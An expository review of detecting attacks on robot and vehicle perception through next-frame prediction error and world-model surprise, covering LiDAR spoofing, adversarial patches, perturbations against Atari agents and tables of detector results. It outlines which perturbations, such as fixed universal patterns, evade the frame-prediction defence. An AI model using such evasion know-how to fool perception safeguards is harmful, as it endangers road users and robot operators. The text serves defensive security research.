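# Detecting attacks on machine perception through errors in next-frame and trajectory prediction

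## How a prediction error becomes a warning of an attack

Prediction-error detection is a way to detect tampering with what a machine perceives. A vehicle or robot predicts what its sensors will record in the next moment, compares the prediction with what they then record, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount. This difference is called the prediction error, or residual. Physical scenes change in fairly regular ways over a fraction of a second, and an attacker's alteration tends to break that regularity, for example by making a car appear from nothing eight metres ahead. Ordinary traffic also breaks it when a child runs out between parked cars or a van pulls into the lane.

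A perception system counts as attacked when an adversary has altered its input. Dirt on a lens, a failing sensor or an unusual accident does not count, although researchers have tested many of these detectors on such cases.

### From sensor data to actions

Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones have much the same architecture, according to the survey *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, and localization estimates the machine's position. Planning then chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

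A neural network takes a camera image and outputs a list of detections, each with a box, a label such as "car" and a confidence score. A LiDAR sensor measures distances by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. This produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, and a second network draws boxes around the clusters that look like objects. Many vehicles then fuse the two sets of detections, for instance by checking whether a LiDAR box, projected into the image, overlaps a camera box. A self-driving car also tracks each object from frame to frame and forecasts where it will go. In some agents, a neural network called a learned policy maps the image directly to a probability for each available action, without listing objects first.

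*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), another such survey, points out that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can end in sudden braking or a collision. In 41 of the 48 studies it reviewed, the attack altered the raw sensor data. An adversary can stick a patch on a sign or vehicle, printed with a pattern that makes the network mislabel or miss the object. Hiding attacks remove a real object from the list of detections, while appearing attacks add one that does not exist.

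LiDAR attacks often try to make the detector report a ghost object, such as a car or pedestrian on an empty road. The attacker sends false return signals to the sensor, which then records points where nothing stands. A few dozen well-placed points can be enough. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) traces how the number of points an attacker could inject grew from 10 in early work to 100 and then 200.

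To make a digital perturbation, an adversary needs access to the image data itself. The adversary adds a tiny amount to each pixel value, computed to change the network's output a great deal. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) capped the change at 0.003 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than one grey level of an 8-bit image.

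Not all of this transfers easily to real roads. Khan and colleagues found that most studies test their attacks on recorded data or in simulation. An error in one component does harm only if it persists through fusion and the later modules. Zhang and colleagues judge that ghost objects closer than five metres remain difficult to produce against modern LiDARs and robust detectors. They consider it more feasible to create a ghost at medium range and move it over many frames until the car's forecast places it in the car's path. This is a problem for a detector based on prediction, because a ghost that has appeared in many frames has a track, which makes its next position easier to predict.

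### The detection loop

Write x_t for the observation at time t and a_t for the action the machine takes. The predictor receives the last few observations and the actions that went with them, and outputs x̂_t, its prediction of the current observation. The sensor then delivers the actual x_t. A distance function d turns the pair into a single number,

e_t = d(x_t, x̂_t),

and the detector raises an alarm if e_t exceeds a threshold τ. The new observation joins the history and the loop starts again.

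Suppose a car approaches a parked van at 10 metres per second and its sensors deliver ten frames per second. If the van was 30 metres away in the last frame, the predictor should place it at 29 metres in the next. If the measured distance is 29.1 metres, the error is 0.1 metres and there is no alarm. If a patch on the van makes the object detector miss it, there is no measured distance to compare with the prediction, so the attack detector needs a rule that treats a missing object as a large error.

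The predictor should take the machine's actions as input because the machine's own movement causes much of the change in its camera image. When a car steers left, the whole scene shifts to the right, and a predictor without the steering angle would register an error on every bend. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) checked this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* on three models that take actions as input. They kept the observed frames fixed and gave each model a reversed action instead of the correct one. The error rose in all three models, even though no attacker was involved.

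Many of these predictors are world models. *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a world model as one that compresses observations into a latent state, predicts how that state changes given an action, and can decode a state back into an observation. The latent state, z_t, is a list of numbers that describes the scene. The model has two probability distributions over it. The prior, p(z_t | z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), uses only the previous state and action. The posterior, p(z_t | z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t), also uses the current observation, so any difference between them comes from the latest sensor data. The paper is a proposal and contains no detection results. It notes that a driving planner already has a list of intended actions, which the model can use to predict several steps ahead.

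Engineers train the predictor on ordinary, attack-free data, so building the detector doesn't require knowing the attack in advance. However, anything in the training data then counts as normal. Bogdoll and colleagues warn that driving data collected at scale will include unlabelled anomalies, and a model that has learned to predict them will not flag them later.

A continuing attack poses another problem because the altered frames soon become part of the history the predictor uses. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm when the attacker has designed the perturbation to mislead the policy rather than the predictor. They assumed the attacker did not know about the detector.

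Designs differ in how they respond to large prediction errors. After an alarm, Lin and colleagues let the agent act on the predicted frame instead of the observed one. The safety filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses no alarm. As recent errors grow, it considers a wider range of possible states around the prediction and judges the next action by the worst of them. When no attack caused the errors, the harm from responding to them therefore depends on the design. Extra caution may slow a robot down, whereas a car that discards its camera image because the predictor failed to anticipate a pedestrian risks hitting that pedestrian.

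### Four places to compare

The most literal choice is to compare pixels. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to predict the next frame of surveillance video from the four before it. They scored each prediction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(M² / MSE),

where M is the maximum pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference between predicted and observed pixels. A low ratio means a poor prediction. The abnormal events were things like a bicycle in a walking zone or a fight, not attacks. Their final score also rescales the ratio by the lowest and highest values in the whole test video, which works for a recording but not for a car that has yet to see the rest of its journey.

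Pixel error is poorly suited to detecting digital perturbations. Suppose blur already makes every pixel of the predicted frame wrong by 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation limited to 0.003 per pixel can raise that error to at most 0.053, and ordinary variation in the blur from frame to frame would probably hide the difference. A printed patch or a vanished object changes fewer pixels, but it changes each of them by much more.

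A second option is to measure the error in the latent state. Cao and Bansal take the straight-line distance between the state their model predicted and the state it infers after the observation arrives, e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖₂. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, instead compare whole distributions using surprise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how far the observation moved the model's distribution over states. They tested it on lasting changes to games and simulated control tasks, again without an attacker. A latent comparison can ignore detail that the compression discards, but the errors have no physical unit and their sizes can't be compared between models.

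Object positions are easier to interpret. You et al. use a motion model to predict, from past LiDAR frames, the class of object in each cell of a grid seen from above. An object detector meanwhile draws boxes from the current frame alone. If most of the cells inside a box have a different label from the box, the system flags the object. A fake object inserted into a single frame has no history, so the model should label most of the cells beneath it "background". You et al. tested the system with fake objects that they inserted into recorded driving data. Other systems measure the error as the distance in metres between a road user's forecast and observed positions. Both approaches check only the objects that the detector reports, so they miss any alteration that leaves the list of objects unchanged.

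Finally, a detector can compare the actions the policy would choose. Lin and colleagues run the same policy on the observed frame and on the predicted one, then add up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. A perturbation that barely changes the pixels can still produce a large distance here, because the attacker designed it to change the action. They tested this method under attack in five Atari games. However, the comparison responds only to differences that affect the next decision, so a patch that has not yet changed the policy's output raises no alarm, even if it will change that output a second later.

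### Why a large error has several causes

In all four places, e_t measures disagreement between a prediction and an observation. It does not identify the source of the disagreement.

A prediction error can come from an attack, but it can also come from an event that nobody could have predicted from the available data. A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait, and the last ten frames may look the same in both cases. A predictor that picks one outcome will sometimes be wrong, and one that averages the two will be somewhat wrong every time. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data of the same kind does not remove it.

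Prediction error can also rise because the predictor never learned the scene, a case of epistemic uncertainty. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car 1.5 times as fast. The prediction error rose when the car entered the zone. This was the right response for their purpose of making the car more careful, but it would have been a false alarm as a warning of an attack. The test also gives a reason to prefer observed error to a model's own estimate of its uncertainty. One common estimate, disagreement among an ensemble of predictors, stayed low in the zone even though the predictions were wrong.

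A detector that relies only on surprise cannot distinguish a sensor fault, such as a noisy camera, from an attack. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) found that surprise grew with the intensity of the noise they injected in two simulators. The prediction may also be wrong without an attack, since the survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists hallucinated objects and broken temporal consistency among the world-model failures that need no malicious input.

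Hristov and colleagues rendered videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. The video model V-JEPA2-G had a higher average error when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform, so the error depended on the type of motion rather than on whether it was physically possible. A threshold fitted on separate scenes flagged about 69% of the physically possible clips, including every one in which the sphere came to rest on the platform. The test used synthetic videos and one model, with no attacker, so this figure is not a false alarm rate for driving. The result still undercuts the assumption that a trained video predictor will have small errors on events just because they are ordinary.

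### Measuring how well a detector works

The detection rate is the share of attacked frames on which the detector raises an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of attack-free frames on which it does. Lowering the threshold τ increases both rates.

The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC depends heavily on the test data. Liu and colleagues' method reached 0.954 on one set of pedestrian videos and 0.728 on another.

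An invented example shows how the three measures interact. Suppose that prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every condition, and that the mean error is 1 on a quiet road, 1.8 in busy traffic and 2 under attack.

| Threshold | Attacked frames caught | Quiet frames flagged | Busy frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84% | 16% | 73% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 34% |
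| 2.8 | 5.5% | 0.02% | 2.3% |

At a threshold of 2, the detector looks tolerable on the quiet road, where it catches half of the attacked frames and wrongly flags about one in 44 unattacked frames. In busy traffic, it wrongly flags one in three. Raising the threshold to 2.8 lowers the false alarm rate in busy traffic to about one in 44, but the detector then misses nearly 95% of attacked frames.

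The AUC for the same detector and attack changes just as much with the choice of normal frames. It is about 0.92 against quiet frames, about 0.61 against busy ones, and roughly 0.77 against equal numbers of each.

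## Next-frame prediction for Atari agents under attack

Atari games suit prediction-error detection unusually well because the next frame mostly follows from the last few frames and the player's move, and a researcher can alter any pixel before the agent receives it. In 2017, Lin and colleagues used these games to test what they believed was the first method to defend a learned policy using consistency between frames.

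Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN estimates how much future reward each action will bring and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. It receives the last four frames, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and chooses an action 15 times a second. Lin and colleagues trained three agents, from different random starting weights, for each of five games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man.

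### Predicting the next frame from the action

The predictor follows a design by Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015), in *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*. An encoder turns the last four frames into a list of 2,048 features, h. A middle layer changes these features according to the player's action, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The middle layer computes

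h′ = W_dec (W_enc h ⊙ W_act a) + b,

where a is a vector with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all the others, the W matrices and b are learned, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. Because of this multiplication, "left" and "right" change the same picture in different ways. Oh and colleagues also trained a version that did not receive the action. In Seaquest, it predicted the movement of the other objects, but the player's submarine disappeared from its predictions after a few steps.

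To collect training data, Lin and colleagues had their agents play with 30% of moves chosen at random and recorded one million frames per game. They trained the predictor to minimize squared pixel error, first one step ahead, then three, then five. In the three- and five-step phases, the network takes its own earlier predictions as input, which trains it to keep small errors from growing.

Squared pixel error penalizes a predictor very little for leaving out a bullet, because a bullet covers only a few pixels. Oh and colleagues found that their networks had difficulty predicting the bullets in Space Invaders. The networks also had difficulty in Seaquest, where new objects enter from the left or right at random. They predicted plausible objects, but often not the ones that then appeared. These errors occurred without an attacker, and Seaquest is one of the five games that Lin and colleagues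 later used.

### Comparing actions and replacing the frame

A perturbation of at most 0.003 per pixel is easily lost in the predictor's own blur, so Lin and colleagues compared the policy's outputs instead. With π for the policy, x_t for the observed frame and x̂_t for the predicted one, the L1 distance between the two action distributions is

D_t = Σ_a | π(a | x_t) − π(a | x̂_t) |.

The distance is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no action in common. (A DQN outputs values, not probabilities, so it needs a conversion such as a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities.)

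In an invented example, an agent can choose up, down or stay. Its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 on the predicted frame, and 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 on a clean observed frame. The L1 distance between the two distributions is 0.1. When an adversary perturbs the observed frame, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, and the distance from the prediction rises to 1.3, although no pixel has visibly changed.

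When D_t exceeds a threshold, the agent chooses its action using the predicted frame. Earlier results from Oh and colleagues gave some reason to expect this to work. They had a DQN play on predicted frames alone, restarting the predictor from true frames at regular intervals. Its scores stayed very close to normal in every game they tried when restarts were only a few steps apart. But the predictor restarted from clean frames, which an agent under continuous attack doesn't have.

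Replacing the observed frame with the predicted one also makes some false alarms more harmful. If the predictor in Seaquest misses an enemy entering the screen, the agent may act on a frame that lacks the enemy. The same problem arises when a car's predictor fails to anticipate a pedestrian.

### Detection and rewards in five games

Lin and colleagues tested three ways of computing a perturbation, all with the 0.003 limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving each pixel by the full limit in the direction that most disturbs the policy's output. The basic iterative method repeats this in smaller steps. The third, by Carlini and Wagner, uses optimization to search for a small but effective change. In all three cases the adversary knew the policy's parameters.

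They compared their detector with three that examine one image at a time:

- Feature squeezing filters the frame, for example with a 2 × 2 median filter, and checks whether the network's output changes.
- An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the frame. It had the same architecture as the predictor, without the action layer, and the same amount of training data.
- The dropout detector runs the policy 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and treats a wide spread of outputs as a warning.

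The adversary attacked each step with probability one half, and each agent played five times per game. Lin and colleagues plotted precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of attacks caught). They judged that their detector compared favourably with the single-image detectors in all five games and against all three attacks.

In this test, only perturbations that changed the agent's action counted as attacks. Lin and colleagues argue that counting failed attempts could make a detector look unreasonably good. It could also make their own detector look worse, since a perturbation that fails to change the action may barely move the action probabilities and so escape detection.

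The high rate of attack matters more. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked steps and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. About 95% of its alarms are correct if the adversary attacks half of all steps, but fewer than 2% are correct if the adversary attacks one step in a thousand. Good precision in these games is therefore weak evidence of good precision where attacks are rare.

Lin and colleagues also measured the agents' reward as they varied the share of attacked steps from none to all, averaging five trials per game. Agents that acted on the predicted frame still performed well even when the adversary attacked a large portion of the steps. Agents that chose a random action after each alarm did not, so the benefit came from the content of the predicted frame and not just from ignoring the attacked one.

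Detection also depended on the predictor's accuracy. In Pong, the detector was tested with copies of the predictor saved at six points in training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations. Copies with lower pixel error gave higher mean average precision, which summarizes the precision-recall curve. This was only one game and one type of predictor, but the result makes sense because a poor prediction can change the policy's choice even without an attack.

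### When the past frames are perturbed too

The defence assumes that the predictor still works when its input frames carry perturbations. Lin and colleagues gave some evidence for this in three games. They attacked in blocks of 200 consecutive frames, far longer than the predictor's history, and the action distance still tracked the periods of attack. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for perturbations recomputed at each step to mislead the policy.

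The defence looks weaker in an independent test by Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They rebuilt it from scratch for DQN agents in Pong and Freeway. Besides FGSM, they used attacks that compute a pattern once and then add it to every state the agent sees. Two of these, UAP-S and UAP-O, search for a pattern that changes the agent's action in at least 95% of recorded states. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in the DQN's input, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. OSFW derives its pattern from the opening of each episode, while OSFW(U) derives one in advance for all episodes. None of these attacks takes the frame predictor into account.

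Pong scores run from −21, a complete defeat, to 21. The table gives average scores over ten episodes for different limits on the change per pixel.

| Attack | No defence, limit 0.01 | Defended, limit 0.01 | Defended, limit 0.02 | Defended, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 5.3 | −14.1 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | −19.7 | −20.0 |
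| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 |

The FGSM row confirms the original result at much larger perturbations than Lin and colleagues tried. Agents that were instead trained to resist perturbations did well against all five attacks at a limit of 0.01, though their score fell to −14.6 against FGSM at 0.02. But the frame-prediction defence was almost useless against OSFW and OSFW(U) in Pong. Tekgul and colleagues describe it as effective against UAP-S, which is generous given an average score of 0.7 at the lowest limit, although the agent lost none of those ten games.

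In Freeway, the defended agent scored 21 to 26 points under the four fixed-pattern attacks at a limit of 0.01. At 0.05, OSFW and OSFW(U) reduced its score to 1 and 0, respectively. Without any attack it scored 32, against 34 for the undefended agent. The defence changes the agent's actions only after an alarm, so false alarms probably caused this two-point loss. In Pong, the defence caused no such loss.

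Fixed patterns may work so much better because the predictor copies them. A pattern present in every past frame is easy to predict, and if it reappears in the predicted frame, the policy makes the same mistake on both frames and the distance stays small. Tekgul and colleagues did not test this explanation. They note only that detection depends on the predictor's accuracy and on the threshold. The alarm may also have gone off and the predicted frames led to bad actions, since a game score does not distinguish this failure from a missed attack.

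Their own alternative learns how often each action follows another in normal play, rather than predicting frames, and raises an alarm when the current episode departs from those frequencies. It detected all five attacks in Pong without error, but was less reliable in some Freeway settings and in Breakout, where an attacked game often ends before enough actions have accumulated. It also doesn't give the agent a substitute frame to act on.

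### An attacker who knows about the predictor

Lin and colleagues tested only an adversary who was unaware of the defence, and they called defending against an aware one an open problem. They expected the stored history to help, because an adversary cannot change frames that the agent has already saved. To mislead the predictor, the adversary must start several steps early, which gives more chances to detect the attack. The adversary applies the fixed patterns at every step anyway, so they enter the history as each frame arrives, which weakens this argument.

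Computing time is not much of an obstacle for attackers either. Lin and colleagues thought slow, iterative attacks might be impractical against robots that operate in real time. But Tekgul and colleagues needed about 0.027 milliseconds to add a precomputed pattern, while an Atari game shows a new frame roughly every 17 milliseconds.

An adversary could also try to make the predictor output a frame that misleads the policy. In 2017, Lin and colleagues knew of no one who had done this. Later work shows that small input changes can at least steer or damage a prediction. *Inter-frame Accelerate Attack against Video Interpolation Models* (2023) reports that invisible perturbations to two frames badly degraded the frame a network generated between them, although interpolating a frame is easier than predicting the next one.

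*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from attacks on four world models, made with full access to their weights. The attacks perturbed an image until the model's encoder gave it nearly the same latent state as a quite different image, so that the model predicted from the wrong starting point. In a simulated arm-reaching task, one model then preferred the actions suited to the false state in 90% of cases. However, none of the tasks was an Atari game, and the perturbation limit in the arm-reaching task was about 0.06, roughly twenty times that of Lin and colleagues.

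Rathbun and colleagues also prove that training the predictor to resist attacks is not enough if its encoder is fragile. If the encoder gives two situations with different outcomes the same latent state, a predictor given only that state must be wrong about at least one of them. The same reasoning applies to the Atari predictor, which also works from encoded features. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments, training only the predictor to resist attacks helped little or not at all, whereas retraining the encoder on perturbed images restored nearly all of two models' planning success. These results are consistent with the narrower claim that a perturbation aimed only at the policy may leave the predictor mostly unaffected.

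Later defences still replace suspicious observations, but they get the replacement from a different source. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, trained a second network to recover the true observation of a simulated robot from a perturbed sequence. Because this network trains on attacked observations, the defence doesn't depend on perturbed history being harmless, but the defender must choose some attacks to train on. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) describes an agent that infers the true state from its history and, in Atari games, uses a generative image model to clean the observed frame instead of discarding it. Attackers have also adapted by generating false frames that fit the agent's history, as Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Diffusion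 Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*.

Lin and colleagues did not expect their method to carry over easily from games to open physical scenes, even without a better attacker, because appearances there vary too much and the immediate future is too uncertain to predict as accurately. They considered the method usable in controlled settings such as indoor robotics, and suggested training the policy and the predictor together so that the policy would learn to tolerate flaws in the predicted frames.

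## World-model surprise in games and robots

Lin and colleagues suggested training the policy and the predictor together, which is close to how Dreamer-family agents learn. Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning method that Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a world model on the agent's experience and trains the policy on sequences that this model generates. Unlike the Atari predictor, which outputs a single picture, a Dreamer model outputs a probability distribution over latent states, so it can represent several possible next moments at once.

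Domberg and Schildbach (2025) note in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* that engineers usually discard the world model after training. They trace the idea of using its prediction errors to detect a changed environment to a 2006 paper by da Silva and colleagues. Detectors built on modern world models are much more recent. *World Model Anomaly Detection with a Latent Linear Prior* (Ikram, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is among the latest papers on them.

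The experiments below involve no adversary. Researchers changed the rules, appearance or physics of a task, added random noise to images, or hit a drone with a broomstick. The results measure the response to changed environments and faults, which could be quite different from the response to an attacker who chooses the change.

### Prior and posterior in Dreamer

A Dreamer model summarizes the past in a list of numbers, the history h_t, which a recurrent network updates at every step:

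h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).

The model's two distributions are conditioned on this history instead of the previous state and action, so the prior is p(z_t | h_t) and the posterior is p(z_t | h_t, x_t). Zollicoffer and colleagues used DreamerV2 for most of their novelty-detection tests. In this version, z_t consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, so both distributions are lists of probabilities.

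Training minimizes a loss with three main terms at each step:

−ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) + β KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)].

The first two terms penalize the model for reconstructing the image and the reward r_t badly. The third is the surprise, multiplied by a weight β. Training could reduce the surprise unhelpfully, by making the posterior as vague as a poor prior, so DreamerV2 puts more weight on improving the prior.

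Training reduces surprise on transitions the agent has experienced, so high surprise later suggests an unfamiliar transition. The detector also needs no second network.

### A small example of surprise

Write q for the posterior. The surprise is

KL[q ‖ p(z_t | h_t)] = Σ_z q(z) ln [q(z) / p(z | h_t)],

which is zero when the prior and posterior agree and grows without limit as they separate. The idea of measuring surprise in this way comes from work by Itti and Baldi in 2005 on human attention.

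Suppose an agent holding the right key tries to open a door, and one latent variable has just two values, "open" and "closed". (Real latent variables rarely have such clear meanings.) The prior gives "open" a probability of 0.90. If the image then shows an open door, the posterior might be 0.98 for "open" and 0.02 for "closed", and the surprise is

0.98 ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.10) ≈ 0.05.

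If the door stays shut, the posterior is 0.98 for "closed" instead, and the surprise is

0.98 ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.90) ≈ 2.16,

about forty times as large.

With an undecided prior of 0.50 for each value, the surprise would be about 0.60 whichever way the door ended up. So even with a well-calibrated model, an ordinary event that could have gone either way produces some surprise, but much less than if the model had confidently predicted the opposite. DreamerV2 sums the surprise over 32 variables, so many small disagreements can add up to as much as one large one.

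### The KL bound

A detector still needs a limit on how much surprise counts as normal. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to setting a threshold by hand because that requires some idea of the anomalies to come. They are only partly right, since an engineer can also choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of normal steps. But their alternative is interesting because its limit changes with every observation.

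It uses an empty history, h_0, to find out what the model would infer without its memory. This gives four distributions over the same latent state:

- q = p(z_t | h_t, x_t), from the history and the image
- p(z_t | h_t), from the history only
- p(z_t | h_0, x_t), from the image only
- p(z_t | h_0), from neither

The derivation starts with how much the image helps a model that has no history. The cross-entropy H(q, p) = −Σ_z q(z) ln p(z) measures how badly a distribution p fits the full posterior q. The benefit of the image is therefore

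H(q, p(z_t | h_0)) − H(q, p(z_t | h_0, x_t)).

Each cross-entropy equals the entropy of q plus a KL divergence, H(q, p) = H(q) + KL[q ‖ p]. The two H(q) terms cancel, which leaves

KL[q ‖ p(z_t | h_0)] − KL[q ‖ p(z_t | h_0, x_t)].

The detector raises no alarm as long as the surprise stays within this benefit:

KL[q ‖ p(z_t | h_t)] ≤ KL[q ‖ p(z_t | h_0)] − KL[q ‖ p(z_t | h_0, x_t)].

If the last term is moved to the left, the rule is that the effect of removing the image plus the effect of removing the history must not exceed the effect of removing both.

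The door example shows two ways to break the rule. Suppose the model gives each value a probability of 0.50 with neither input, and normally gives the correct value 0.95 from the image alone. In the last row, the model gives the correct value a probability of 0.90 from the history, but only 0.20 from an unusual image alone.

| Case | Surprise | Cost of removing both | Cost of removing history | Limit | Alarm |
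|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door opens | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.58 | No |
| Door stays shut | 2.16 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Image alone misleads | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.48 | −0.89 | Yes |

The last case triggers an alarm at any level of surprise, because a KL divergence is never negative and so always exceeds a negative limit.

The rule should hold in normal conditions because training pushes the surprise towards zero while the image remains informative. Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted the surprise and its limit during training in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors, keys and goals. At first the limit was below the surprise, so the detector would have flagged everything. As the model learned, the surprise fell and the limit rose above it.

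The rule has weaker support from theory than from the plots. The proof assumes a correctly specified model whose surprise has fallen to zero. Even then, the inequality holds only if the image, on average under q, makes the latent state more probable than it would be with no input. That condition restates the inequality, so assuming it does not prove the inequality. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the bound a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee. They add that KL divergence is not a true distance, so the bound may fail for reasons unrelated to any change in the environment.

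The lack of a threshold also means operators cannot adjust the KL bound to the false-alarm rate they can tolerate, whether that is one a day or many in return for faster detection.

### Pixel error and an ensemble

Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the bound with two detectors that do need tuning.

PP-MARE, their own simpler variant, measures error in pixels. It draws one latent state from the prior and one from the posterior, decodes both into images and averages the absolute difference over all N pixels:

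(1/N) Σ_i | x̂_prior,i − x̂_posterior,i |.

The detector raises an alarm when this average exceeds a threshold λ. Both images come from the decoder, so the camera image affects the error only through the posterior. Detail that the encoder discards therefore cannot raise the error. The tuned threshold ranged from 0.5 in two Atari games to 7 for a simulated walking robot, which suggests that a fixed pixel threshold works poorly across tasks.

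Danesh and Fern proposed the Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network (RIQN) in 2021. It uses an ensemble of predictors, each of which predicts a distribution for every feature of the next observation. A feature's anomaly score is the average absolute difference between samples from these distributions and the observed value, and a CUSUM test adds up the scores over time. In their comparison, Zollicoffer and colleagues used five predictors, trained RIQN on a million normal transitions, and tuned its CUSUM settings for each environment.

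They then let trained agents act from images in MiniGrid, four Atari games and four simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Partway through an episode, or in some tasks at its first step, they made a lasting change. In one MiniGrid test, the correct key no longer opened the door. In the Atari game Freeway, the cars became invisible but kept moving. In the robot tasks, they lengthened limbs, altered friction or joint damping, or added Gaussian noise to the images. The agents did not learn from the change. They ran each detector on 300 episodes per environment.

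### False alarms, delay and AUC

The KL bound's false positive rate was at most 1% in every unchanged environment. PP-MARE's rate was also at most 1% in most of them, but it was 4% in Boxing and 3% in MiniGrid's door task. RIQN's rates were much higher, at 17% to 43% in the Atari games and 52% in the door task.

How good the bound's result is depends on where in that range the true false-alarm rate lies. At ten steps a second, a 1% rate would still mean six false alarms a minute. The agents had also trained in the unchanged environments and followed their usual policies there. The test included nothing equivalent to cyclists and roadworks on a street that were not in the training data.

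Zollicoffer and colleagues measured delay as the number of steps between a change first becoming observable and the alarm. The table gives this delay and the AUC for some of their results. In the second column, the delay is for the KL bound, but the AUC is calculated from surprise alone, without the moving limit. A high AUC there shows that surprise separates changed steps from normal ones, but not that the bound is a good threshold between them.

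| Task and change | Surprise: AUC (delay in steps) | PP-MARE | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars become invisible | ≥ 0.99 (≤ 0.01) | ≥ 0.99 (2.3) | 0.938 (2.9) |
| Seaquest, gravity grows stronger | 0.949 (45.8) | 0.882 (24.1) | 0.390 (157.3) |
| Kangaroo, player switches floor | 0.787 (9.9) | 0.281 (85.2) | 0.541 (166.3) |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 0.708 (52.6) | 0.605 (22.5) | 0.505 (347.5) |
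| Walker, strong image noise | 0.911 (1.5) | 0.546 (21.1) | 0.986 (2.1) |
| Walker, weak image noise | 0.573 (17.6) | 0.407 (50.9) | 0.883 (2.7) |
| Quadruped, joint damping slightly higher | 0.512 (89.8) | 0.448 (49.1) | 0.426 (94.3) |
| Quadruped, joint damping much higher | 0.507 (112.9) | 0.415 (52.9) | 0.489 (103.0) |

The invisible cars in Freeway resemble the result of a hiding attack, and the bound flagged them almost immediately. This is encouraging, but every car in this test vanished at the same time, and an attacker who hides one distant car changes much less of the scene.

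Surprise performed poorly when a change was barely visible in each image. In Boxing, the bound took more than 50 steps on average to detect the disabled arm, even counting from the agent's first attempt to use it. For the quadruped with stiffer joints, surprise had an AUC of only about 0.51, and PP-MARE and RIQN also failed. One likely explanation is that slightly slower joints barely change the image from one frame to the next, even though the robot's gait changes over a longer period.

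An AUC below 0.5 means that changed steps tended to score lower than normal ones. In Kangaroo, PP-MARE had an AUC of 0.281, so a large pixel error was a sign of normal play. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute this to the measure, because pixel differences are a weak indicator of whether two images differ in content.

The noise tests come closest to an attack on perception because they change what the agent sees without changing its surroundings. With strong noise (a standard deviation of 30), surprise had an AUC of 0.911 for the walker and at least 0.99 for the other three robots. With weak noise (a standard deviation of 5), its AUC ranged from 0.573 to 0.853, and RIQN scored higher in all four tasks. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255, as they usually do, the weak noise had a standard deviation of about 0.02 of the full range, several times the limit of 0.003 that Lin and colleagues set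 for their perturbations. Random noise and computed perturbations affect an encoder very differently, so the tests don't establish how surprise would respond to a computed perturbation, but the weak-noise results give little reason to rely on surprise to detect one.

RIQN's short delays in the robot tasks also call for some caution, because its false positive rate there averaged 27.5% and reached 68% in one task, balancing a pole on a cart. A detector that raised alarms at random on 27.5% of steps would have an average delay of under three steps. Comparing delays fairly would require tuning all the detectors to the same false positive rate, which was not done here.

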